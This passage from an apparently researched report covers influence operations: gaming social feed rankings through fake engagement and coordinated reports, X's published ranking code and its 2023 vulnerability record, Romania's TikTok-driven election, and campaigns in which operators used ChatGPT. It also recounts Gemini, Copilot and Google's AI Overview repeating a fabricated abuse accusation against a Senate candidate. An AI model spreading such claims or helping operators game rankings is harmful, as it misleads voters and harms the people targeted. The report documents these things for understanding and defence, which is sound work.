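The share was close to zero before each story appeared and averaged about 8% in the following week. It is a better measure than a view count because it counts only posts that somebody wrote or shared. But it also includes posts by bots and posts that debunk a story, since a post refuting the Cartier story still contains the word "Cartier". The 8% therefore measures how much of the conversation a story took up, including efforts to refute it. Linvill argues that the operators want to change what people talk about, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

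### Pushing a rival down

Suppose the neighbour who objects to the shopping centre posts the photograph of the school team on the playing fields. The firm's accounts could block her, mute her and report the photograph. These reactions might affect her through both the ranking and moderation.

In the ranking, a report has a large negative weight, −234 in X's August code. The photograph scored 0.17 for the baker, so its score would fall to zero if the model put the chance that he would report it at:

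0.17 ÷ 234 ≈ 0.00073, or about 1 in 1,400

That is a small probability, but the route is harder than it suggests because the firm can't set the baker's probability. It can only file reports from its own accounts, and these raise his probability if the model predicts that he will behave like them. That is unlikely if the accounts constantly praise shopping centres and he doesn't. Reports made outside the home feed also don't count towards the ranking. The route may once have been easier, since a 2023 entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities treated coordinated blocking as a real attack on Twitter's earlier system.

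People can also manipulate moderation by filing large numbers of complaints, which can lead a platform to review a post or suspend an account. The account's owner may then be unable to post until an appeal succeeds. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that reported critics of the government hundreds and sometimes thousands of times. Some of its members created fake accounts in a critic's name and reported the critic's real account as the impostor. Such attacks fail when reviewers judge the post itself rather than the number of complaints, but checking every complaint by hand is expensive.

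An attacker can also use fake engagement against a rival. In September 2026, several independent Russian news outlets, including Meduza, suddenly gained thousands of suspicious followers on Telegram, according to Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026). Nobody knows who was responsible. One plausible aim was to make the outlets look as if they buy followers, which could harm their reputation or lead Telegram to act against them. Fake engagement on an account therefore doesn't prove that its owner paid for it.

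### What fake engagement costs

Operators rarely have to build their own systems for faking engagement. In Turkey, agencies openly sold places on Twitter's trending list and even advertised through the fake trends they created.

In autumn 2020, NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement from three Russian sellers to see how the platforms would respond. For €300, it received 323,202 views, 9,690 likes, 3,726 shares and 1,150 comments across Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok. After four weeks, more than 98% of this engagement remained. Views made up nearly all of the total, but more than 95% of the likes, shares and comments also remained.

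Those prices and removal rates are six years old, and the platforms have changed since. A fake like may also survive without having any effect, because a platform can keep it in the displayed count but ignore it in its ranking. An outside buyer would have no way of seeing this.

University of Cambridge researchers launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in December 2025. It tracks what sellers charge to get a new fake account past a platform's phone check. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. The difference suggests that national rules on phone numbers can make fake accounts much more expensive, even on the same platforms.

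The researchers also found that in the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by about 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, which suggests that demand grew. They did not find the same rise for Facebook or Instagram. This may be because a Telegram or WhatsApp account shows the country of its phone number, so an operator needs local accounts, while an account registered abroad can pass as local on Facebook.

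The index covers the price of opening an account but not the cost of making it useful. Margaret's account also needs a history, some followers and replies that sound like a retired nurse wrote them. People used to provide these, which cost much more than a phone check, and language models have made this work cheaper.

### TikTok and the Romanian election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had placed him well behind the leaders. He had declared no campaign spending and campaigned largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the planned run-off.

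The court acted after President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these dated from 2016 and had been mostly inactive until those two weeks. According to the documents, organisers used Telegram to tell supporters what to post, and one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The documents compared the campaign with Russian operations in other countries and suggested that a state was behind it, but they contained no technical evidence linking the accounts to Russia. The court's ruling also mentioned the opaque use of AI, although the published documents contained little about it.

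Some of this is now better supported. In December 2024, TikTok announced that it had removed a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party. This is good evidence of large-scale bought engagement, but it does not show who paid or that these were the accounts in the intelligence documents.

Some of Georgescu's visibility came from real Romanian influencers with real audiences, so fake accounts can't explain all of it. The influencers had made paid videos that described an ideal president without naming anyone, and Georgescu's supporters filled the comments with his name. The news site Snoop reported, citing the Romanian tax authority's findings, that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for the campaign. The party said that somebody had hijacked it.

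Russia's role remains disputed. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general described a Russian campaign of online manipulation around the election and charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which he denies. But the charges mainly concern events after the annulment and do not establish who controlled the TikTok accounts. In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee cited TikTok's statement to the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. That statement could be consistent with TikTok's earlier removal of 27,217 accounts if someone outside the campaign bought the engagement.

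The annulment is disputed too. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It also noted how hard it is to prove that an online campaign changed a result. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok over whether the company managed the risks to the election properly, but the case does not address whether Georgescu would have lost without the fake accounts.

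Georgescu's videos may have spread because fake accounts raised their predicted appeal, because paid influencers promoted them, or because many Romanians liked what he said. Each of these causes could have strengthened the others. To separate them, investigators would need TikTok's records of which users saw the videos and what engagement led the system to recommend them.

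## What published ranking code gives attackers and auditors

Nobody outside TikTok can check how its feed treated Georgescu's videos. X has published its ranking code, so outsiders can check much more about its feed, but they can also find more to exploit.

### The releases and their gaps

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Fortune (2023), Musk wanted volunteers to help improve the algorithm and people to see for themselves whether Twitter was "shadow banning" users, or quietly hiding their posts.

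Musk promised to keep the code current, but outsiders spent long periods studying old code. Twitter changed the file of reaction weights soon after the release, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time, and X updated the repository in September 2025. Social Media Today was therefore slightly unfair when it wrote in January 2026 that X had never updated the code.

PPC Land quotes a post of 10 January 2026 in which Musk promised to publish X's rebuilt system in seven days and to repeat the release every four weeks. X published the system on 20 January. That schedule would have produced seven updates by 13 August, but X made two major ones, on 15 May and 13 August.

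| Did the release include it? | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that gathers and sorts posts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Weight of each reaction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trained production model | No | No | No, only a small demonstration model | No, only a small demonstration model |
| Training data | No | No | No | No |
| Spam and safety filters | Some models and rules | Basic filters | Some classifiers | Many rules, but not the classifiers' prompts or some cut-offs |

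X withheld the reaction weights in January for "security reasons", according to Dataconomy. They were still missing in May. Roberg (2026) found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code referred to more than sixty named settings that X had not released. Readers could see that a predicted report lowered a post's score, but not by how much.

In August, X published the weights after all. Keith Coleman, its head of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" by what the company was releasing, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The public codebase grew by a factor of 10 to 15.

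X's published code still lacks some important parts. *What's missing* lists the live model, the advertising auction and the code that builds each user's history. X also replaced several safety cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99. It left out the prompts that tell its language models how to recognise coordinated spam. According to a comment in the code, X did this to reduce "gameability".

A month earlier, Musk had promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). He also said he would invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched the public code. The August release covered the feed but not the rest of X. When Musk made the promise, Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

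### The vulnerability record of April 2023

Three days after the first release, somebody listed part of Twitter's ranking system as a security flaw in the main public register of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), people who controlled several accounts could lower another account's reputation score by having them all unfollow, mute, block and report it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-22211* (2023) credits the entry to a user called Redknightlois.

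Twitter's 2023 code did include a reputation score. X describes this component, Tweepcred, as using PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. In its basic form, PageRank treats each follow as a vote:

R(u) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(v)/L(v)

R(u) is the reputation of account u, N is the number of accounts, and d is a constant, often 0.85. The sum covers every account v that follows u, and L(v) is the number of accounts that v follows. A vote therefore counts for more if it comes from a high-reputation account that follows few others.

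Under this basic formula, thirty new persona accounts could do little harm by following and then unfollowing the neighbour who objects to the shopping centre, because the accounts have hardly any reputation to pass on. The formula does not include blocks, mutes or reports, so if these lowered her standing, they must have done so through another part of the system.

The entry also claims that people exploited the weakness in March and April 2023, but it identifies no attacker or victim and gives no figure for lost reach. Twitter published the code on March 31, so anyone who exploited the weakness before then did so without the published code.

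Twitter replied that letting users react in these ways and having those reactions affect ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". MITRE added the reply on 2 June and marked the entry as disputed. Twitter had a reasonable point, since someone who blocks an abusive account presumably wants to see less of it, and the ranking should reflect that. But Twitter did not address whether complaints from thirty accounts run from one office should be counted separately.

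The US government's vulnerability database rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or high, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). About 3.9 points are for how easy the attack is and 3.6 are for its impact. The impact figure is based on counting a lower reputation score as a total loss of service, like a server being knocked offline, so the rating doesn't measure how much reach a victim would lose.

X's current ranking ignores negative reactions made outside the home feed, which makes this kind of attack harder. But Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the code, reports that the August 2026 version still refers to a PageRank score and uses it to exempt some accounts from a spam check. It is not publicly known whether blocks and reports can lower that score.

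### How readable code could help an operator

An operator without the code has to learn by experiment. Suppose the property developer's firm wants to know whether posts that invite replies get more views than posts that invite likes. A common rule of thumb for the number of posts it needs of each kind is:

n ≈ 16 × (spread of views ÷ difference to detect)²

View counts vary widely. If their standard deviation is twice the average and the firm wants to detect a difference of 10% of the average, it needs 16 × (2 ÷ 0.1)² = 6,400 posts of each kind. These inputs are invented, but they show why guessing from a few successful posts works badly. With the August code, the firm could have looked up the weights of a reply and a like in minutes.

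An operator with many AI agents gains less from the code. A thousand persona accounts could publish those 12,800 posts with about 13 each, although that many similar posts might attract attention. Published code therefore probably saves the most effort for small operators, who lack the resources to experiment on this scale.

The August release runs to 370,523 lines, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence. Few people will read it, but a coding agent can. *x-algo* (2026), a public project, analysed the May code and turned the findings into a "growth toolkit" that runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The toolkit is for people who want a bigger audience, and nothing connects it to an influence operation. But someone running such an operation could have an agent do the same work and repeat it whenever X changes the code.

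An operator could also test ideas on a copy of the system without posting anything that X might notice. X made this partly possible in its May release by including a small trained model of about 3 GB, a script that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish, and a sample collection of posts about sport.

So far, this copy is a poor substitute for the real feed. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale calls it "a toy" and estimates that the production model is at least ten times larger in every respect. The demonstration model also appears to look up posts and authors by their identifiers rather than process the text, so it probably can't predict which of two drafts would appeal more. The firm would also need the baker's history on X to predict how he would react to Margaret's post.

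The arithmetic X applies after predicting a user's reactions is much easier to copy than the prediction itself. With the published weights, anyone can calculate how much a reply adds to a post's score, or how much a second post by the same author loses, but they have to guess the probability of each reaction.

### Why keeping the code secret may not help much

Attackers have manipulated platforms that had not published their ranking code. The fake trends in Turkey began years before Twitter first released its code, and somebody bought engagement for Georgescu on TikTok without seeing TikTok's code. These cases show that attackers don't need the code, though it might still help them.

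X's code may also reveal less than older ranking code because a neural network now makes most of the judgements. According to the company's documentation, the system has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Someone reading the code cannot see what the network has learned about the baker.

That answer works well for the network's predictions but poorly for the rules around them. X's staff still choose the weight of each reaction, the penalty for several posts by one author and the conditions under which a new post is shown to strangers as a test. These rules are readable and would be the easiest for an operator to use.

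Security engineers have a more general argument for openness. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Details of a design tend to leak, and a design is much harder to replace than a key. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts find its flaws.

The principle doesn't apply well to ranking. Someone who knows everything about a modern cipher except its 128-bit key still faces 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try. A ranking system has no such key, so an operator who knows the formula needs only accounts to act on it. The system's inputs are likes, replies, follows and blocks, which any account can supply, and a like from Margaret looks the same as a like from a real retired nurse.

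A ranking flaw can also be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug. Twitter could have stopped the attack in the 2023 vulnerability record by ignoring all blocks and reports, but then it would also have ignored people with good reasons to complain. It needed a way to tell those people from attackers, and attackers adapt to any published method.

X published how its feed scores posts but withheld some of the prompts it uses to catch cheating, so it seems to have drawn the line between public and secret roughly there. Those prompts are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key, because it can rewrite them in an afternoon.

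A platform can also rely on defences that still work when everyone understands them, such as making it hard for an account to gain influence. Reading the code does not make a phone check any easier for an operator to pass. PageRank is partly protected in the same way, because knowing the formula does not give an operator respected followers.

Openness can improve security only if the company fixes what outsiders find. Redknightlois reported a weakness within days of the first code release, but Twitter declined to call it a weakness. Private reports about the trending lists were no more effective.

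#### Whether any campaign has used the code

No published case shows an influence operation using X's released code. The 2023 vulnerability record comes closest, but it names no campaign, and some of the alleged exploitation may have happened before the release.

In Matryoshka, the best-documented campaign since the August release, bots inflated view counts but supplied almost no likes or reposts. An operator working from the published weights would do nearly the opposite. However, the network may not have been trying to improve its ranking.

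Even so, a campaign could use the code without anyone noticing. Downloading a public file leaves no trace on X, and a post written with the weights in mind looks like any other post that invites replies. As marketers and ordinary users adopt the same tactics, those posts will stand out even less. Evidence that a campaign used the code would more likely come from leaked plans or from an AI company's records of what an operator asked its model to do.

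### What auditors have learned

CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the first ranking code Twitter released, in 2023, boosted paying subscribers. The code also contained labels for measuring how particular groups of users were doing, which Twitter deleted after people noticed them.

In the August 2026 release, Onyx Digital Intelligence examined how X deals with coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads the conversation and picks out suspicious replies, and fixed rules then confirm or reject its choices. A confirmed reply gets a ranking score of zero and a label that limits its visibility.

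The spam check on replies skips some conversations and some accounts, including accounts with a high internal reputation and those with the grey badge X gives to governments and international organisations. X did not mention these exemptions in its announcement. Whether a government's replies should be exempt from a spam check is a political question, and the public could not have debated it without seeing the code. But spammers can also use the code to learn which replies the check will miss.

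X also released a tool called "Under the Hood" with the August code. People who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a summary of any labels X has applied to their account or posts. Margaret could use it to learn that a spam classifier had flagged her. But the summary covers a whole month, so it may not show which post was affected or why.

The published code doesn't settle the old complaint that the feed favours particular people or political views. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg doubted that the January release would bring clarity, because any bias would now be in what the model has learned rather than in a identifiable line of code, and X had not published the model's weights. The August release dealt with the missing weights, but not with the difficulty of finding bias in a learned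 model.

Dataconomy reported a similar criticism from the computer scientist John Thickstun, who argued that these decisions were moving beyond the understanding even of X's own engineers. If he is right, publishing the trained model would help, but researchers would still need to run it on many different users and posts and compare the results.

Slashdot readers disagreed about research that found views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Some took this as proof that X had boosted him. Another replied that the endorsement was huge news, so more people would have looked at his posts anyway. Auditors with the complete code from that month might find a written rule favouring Musk, but the code would not show them a preference the model had learned from users' behaviour.

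Outsiders also can't confirm that the public code is what X runs. To check this convincingly, independent reviewers would need to generate feeds using the production model and a sample of users' histories, then compare them with the feeds X served. Musk's promise of outside reviewers could lead to such a check, but X has not published one.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. The Act does not require X to publish its code, and a platform could comply with Article 27 through a good help page. Musk's releases give far more technical detail than the article requires, but 370,523 lines of code are of little use as a plain-language explanation.

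Article 40 lets regulators demand explanations of how a very large platform's recommender system works, and lets approved researchers apply for internal data to study risks such as election manipulation. Article 40(12) separately requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. For research on influence operations, this data may be more useful than the code, since it can show which posts spread and which accounts spread them.

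A platform can ask to change a request for internal data if granting it would create a serious security risk. Onyx Digital Intelligence argues that Article 27 has no similar exception for information that might help people game a feed. On that reading, X may withhold its spam prompts because no rule requires it to publish them, not because the law accepts its reason for withholding them. This is a blogger's interpretation, not a court's.

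#### The cases against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, as Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reported. According to eucrim, a European law journal, X's advertising archive left out important information, including who had paid for each ad, and X had failed to give researchers effective access to public data under Article 40(12). The Commission also objected to the blue checkmark, which X sold without properly verifying who was behind an account. The decision was not about how X ranks posts.

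Those failures make persona accounts harder to investigate. A paid checkmark can make an invented person look genuine, and researchers without data have trouble finding the other accounts run from the same office. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

The Commission's older inquiry, into the ranking itself, began in December 2023 and is still open. The Commission extended it on 26 January 2026, six days after X published its rebuilt system. According to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026), the Commission wants to establish whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. Publishing the code does not answer that question, because a company can publish a system's code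 without having studied its risks.

On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about the Grok chatbot, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The two cases are easy to confuse because X also calls the model behind its feed Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the chatbot case as undecided on 3 December, and the Commission had not announced a decision on the recommender by then.

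Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing the chatbot in any of them. She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which parts of their service to assess. If the Commission can't enforce the law over images of child abuse, she doubts that it will be able to do so over more contested risks such as disinformation.

The Commission has moved further against TikTok. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that the "For You" feed broke the Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest the finding. It has never published as much ranking code as X, so the Commission evidently did not need a public release to build a case against a feed.

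## Campaigns known to have used AI

Most of what the public knows about campaigns that use AI comes from AI companies, which can read the requests operators send to their models. Much of the rest comes from fact-checkers, leaked documents and hacked correspondence. OpenAI described five campaigns in reports it published in June, August and October 2026.

### How OpenAI grades a campaign's impact

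OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, devised it in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. It has six categories:

| Category | What happened to the material |
|---|---|
| One | It stayed in one community on one platform |
| Two | It appeared on several platforms without spreading beyond the campaign's own circle, or spread on only one platform |
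| Three | It spread among real users on several platforms |
| Four | News media outside social networks picked it up |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplified it |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or carried a call for violence |

A campaign's category depends on the furthest point that any of its material reached. If a senator repeats one of its stories, the whole campaign can enter Category Five, even if almost nobody read anything else it published. The numbers are ranks, so a Category Four campaign has not necessarily had twice the impact of a Category Two campaign.

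### Chinese accounts and American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that served provincial governments.

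The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and make pictures about data centres raising ordinary families' electricity bills. In one request, they asked for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power companies in advance to have supply ready. X accounts that were probably fake then posted the results beside links to real news stories on the same subject. Many Americans were already worried about data centres raising their bills, so the operators needed to invent little besides the personas.

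The same operators also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying, who posts as "Teacher Li". The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about American policy failures, a tactic OpenAI considered new. If he had, a real person would have delivered the message to his own audience.

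The operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. In one, they analysed how Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising and recommendation systems could bring posts to new audiences, and proposed testing different topics and formats. This is direct evidence that operators study recommender systems, even when the platform has not published its ranking code. OpenAI reported no evidence that the plan worked, and found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

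OpenAI called the second group "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators asked for comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user described his accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The requests used the vocabulary of China's police and public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

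The campaign's X accounts were also linked to a set of accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI's models had not written those posts. The evidence for the link is that the two sets of accounts reposted one another and that accounts from both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. OpenAI put the activity in Category One because most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement.

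OpenAI depends on new data centres, and one set of accounts attacked the company itself, so it benefits commercially if people associate such criticism with China. Its report calls the debate over data centres legitimate and does not claim that the campaign shifted opinion, but outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the attribution. A few unread comments from China are no reason to doubt that American objections to data centres are sincere.

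### A think tank made of other people's work

The campaign that OpenAI exposed in August centred on the International Burke Institute, a sham Israel-based think tank with an index of national "sovereignty". OpenAI concluded that the people using ChatGPT to promote it were very likely in Russia. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to remove any linguistic clues to their origin.

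ChatGPT wrote social media posts and replies that directed people to the institute's website, but it did not write the articles on the site. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Other material looked like machine translation from a Slavic language. An article on German politics, for example, referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called their government of 2021 the traffic-light coalition.

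The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it also listed at least three current or former experts from her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the site. The campaign often used AI-made profile photographs and videos of people talking to the camera. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic sites.

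The ChatGPT accounts are more firmly attributed than the institute. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute has disputed press coverage of the case in an unsigned statement. Brandt notes that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute.

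Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI and Brandt consider the research institute the operators built more significant than the audience they reached. That judgement is about what the operators might do later, since an institute with a respectable website is useful to them only if journalists or officials start to cite it.

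### A research centre and seven journalists

OpenAI's October report covers a Russian and an Iranian operation. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", except that AI made some workflows easier (quoted in Antoniuk).

#### The Russian operation

OpenAI calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented person through whom the operators apparently controlled their research centre in Latin America, the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

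OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology, also called La Compania, but did not say who was responsible. Politology reportedly took over influence work once run by associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to Huo, the case also provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign material with its models. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, some of these circulated online, and fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted at least some of the claims.

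One of the internal reports describes a hoax from May 2026. The operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and had told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement's fighters massacred Poles during the Second World War. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

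OpenAI put the operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. A reaction like the politician's can qualify an operation for this grade. But the hoax needed only an email address and some knowledge of Polish history, so the grade, the highest OpenAI has given, is poor evidence of what AI can add to a campaign. OpenAI also warned against taking the operators' statements about their own impact at face value, because they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

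#### The Iranian operation

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", described himself as an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information about his account placed it in Iran.

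AI probably helped the operators most with their English. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that it had helped them write text that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. They didn't need it for volume, because a hundred articles over 15 months is about one per invented journalist per month, which an ordinary freelancer could easily manage.

Some articles were easier to place than others. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, the outlets included Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review community posts before publication. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many people read the articles.

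The same operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. It thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but could not identify the contractor.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It concluded that campaigns whose material appears in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If "further" means a higher category, part of this result comes from how the scale is defined, because a story that mainstream media pick up belongs in Category Four however few people read it. The conclusion is still plausible, and OpenAI's investigators reached a similar one early on. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase output and improve translation but did not solve the main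 problem of getting the material to people in a credible way.

### The fake accusation against James Talarico

Storm-1516's video about the Texas Senate candidate reached a large displayed count within a day. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, gives the most detailed account of how it spread, though he writes for a partisan newsletter. Together with Brandt's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, it gives this sequence:

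1. In September 2026, somebody opened an X account under a real man's name and photograph, then waited about a month.
2. On 20 October the account posted the video. A man told the camera that Talarico had taught him English in sixth grade in San Antonio and had assaulted him in 2012.
3. Fifteen bots shared the video at once.
4. A right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up.
5. By the next day the video had more than 500,000 views.
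6. X suspended the account that had posted it. By then, the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day.

Fifteen bots could not have provided that audience, but they may have made the post look active when the larger account noticed it. Even if every follower of that account had watched once, they would have supplied only 37% of the first 500,000 views. The rest came from other people's feeds, repeat viewing or automated views, and only X could establish the proportions. There is no specific evidence that this count was inflated, such as the sudden stops seen in the Matryoshka counts.

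The San Antonio police had no report of the alleged assault. Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 with high confidence the day after it appeared, and Brandt writes that other independent researchers made the same connection. The attribution rests partly on the video's close resemblance to an accusation the group spread in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president and also a former teacher. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, studied 77 of the group's operations in 2025 and found links to Russian military intelligence. The attribution to Russia is therefore stronger than in most of the cases here, although the public does not know who made this video.

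#### The chatbots that repeated it

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard's analysts asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above ordinary search results, also repeated it, although the pages it cited did not mention the matter. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither replied to NewsGuard's questions.

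Training a model takes weeks or months, so these products could hardly have learned of a day-old video from training. They presumably found the claim through web search. Brandt calls the conditions that made this likely a data void, which forms when people start asking about a new claim before anyone reliable has written about it. Most of the available material then comes from whoever invented the claim. Search engines have had this problem for years, but they list pages whose origins a user can see, while a chatbot combines the pages into one answer in its own words.

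The operators of the "Pravda" network apparently flooded the web with articles to get them into training data. In the Talarico case, by contrast, Brandt finds it unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots, and suggests that it may simply have benefited from them. She recommends that chatbots warn users when information on a subject is scarce, especially close to an election.

Brandt also argues that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. The published evidence doesn't establish this. NewsGuard reported how the chatbots answered its own analysts, and neither Google nor Microsoft has said how many voters asked the same thing during those hours. Many who did had probably heard of the accusation already, and for them the chatbot made it sound confirmed. The Breakout Scale has no category for this effect because Nimmo devised it two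 years before ChatGPT existed.

### What operators tell their superiors

Investigators usually have to infer an operator's aims from what they can see. Internal documents reveal the aims directly, but the people who write them often have a reason to exaggerate.

The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, obtained hacked correspondence between the Russian Presidential Administration and the Agency for Social Design, the contractor behind Doppelgänger. The network is named for passing off invented stories as articles from real Western news outlets. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a team of several hundred people who have worked under the Presidential Administration since 2022. The team's strategists use AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country, and its designers make deepfakes.

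The agency collected press clippings about the group's work in a folder intended for the Presidential Administration. One set concerned a late-2023 story that President Zelensky's circle had bought yachts. DC Weekly, a fake American news site, published the story in English. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted it, and JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose Social Security benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. The folder included both such reposts and articles debunking the story.

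After studying an earlier leak from the same agency, the disinformation historian Thomas Rid argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that a contractor can present almost any attention as success if it files debunkings as proof of its work. The folder shows that the agency, another Russian contractor, collected signs of attention for the officials above it, but it doesn't prove that Matryoshka's operators inflate view counts for the same reason.

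The agency may also have taken credit for someone else's work with the yacht story. Researchers at Clemson traced DC Weekly to the network now called Storm-1516, which most investigators treat as separate from Doppelgänger. Either the two cooperate more closely than outsiders thought, or the agency claimed a success that was not its own. OpenAI saw the same habit in the Dark Clark reports. Lyndell, who had access to far more of the correspondence than the flattering parts, concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

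In February 2026 OpenAI reported on ChatGPT users connected to Rybar, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel with around 1.4 million subscribers. According to The Record, the users had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. They asked about electoral processes in Burundi and Cameroon and discussed options for Madagascar, including ways to inflame protests. The most ambitious project had a proposed annual budget of up to $600,000. That is what the users hoped to be paid, and the proposal doesn't establish that anyone paid it or that the team ever existed.

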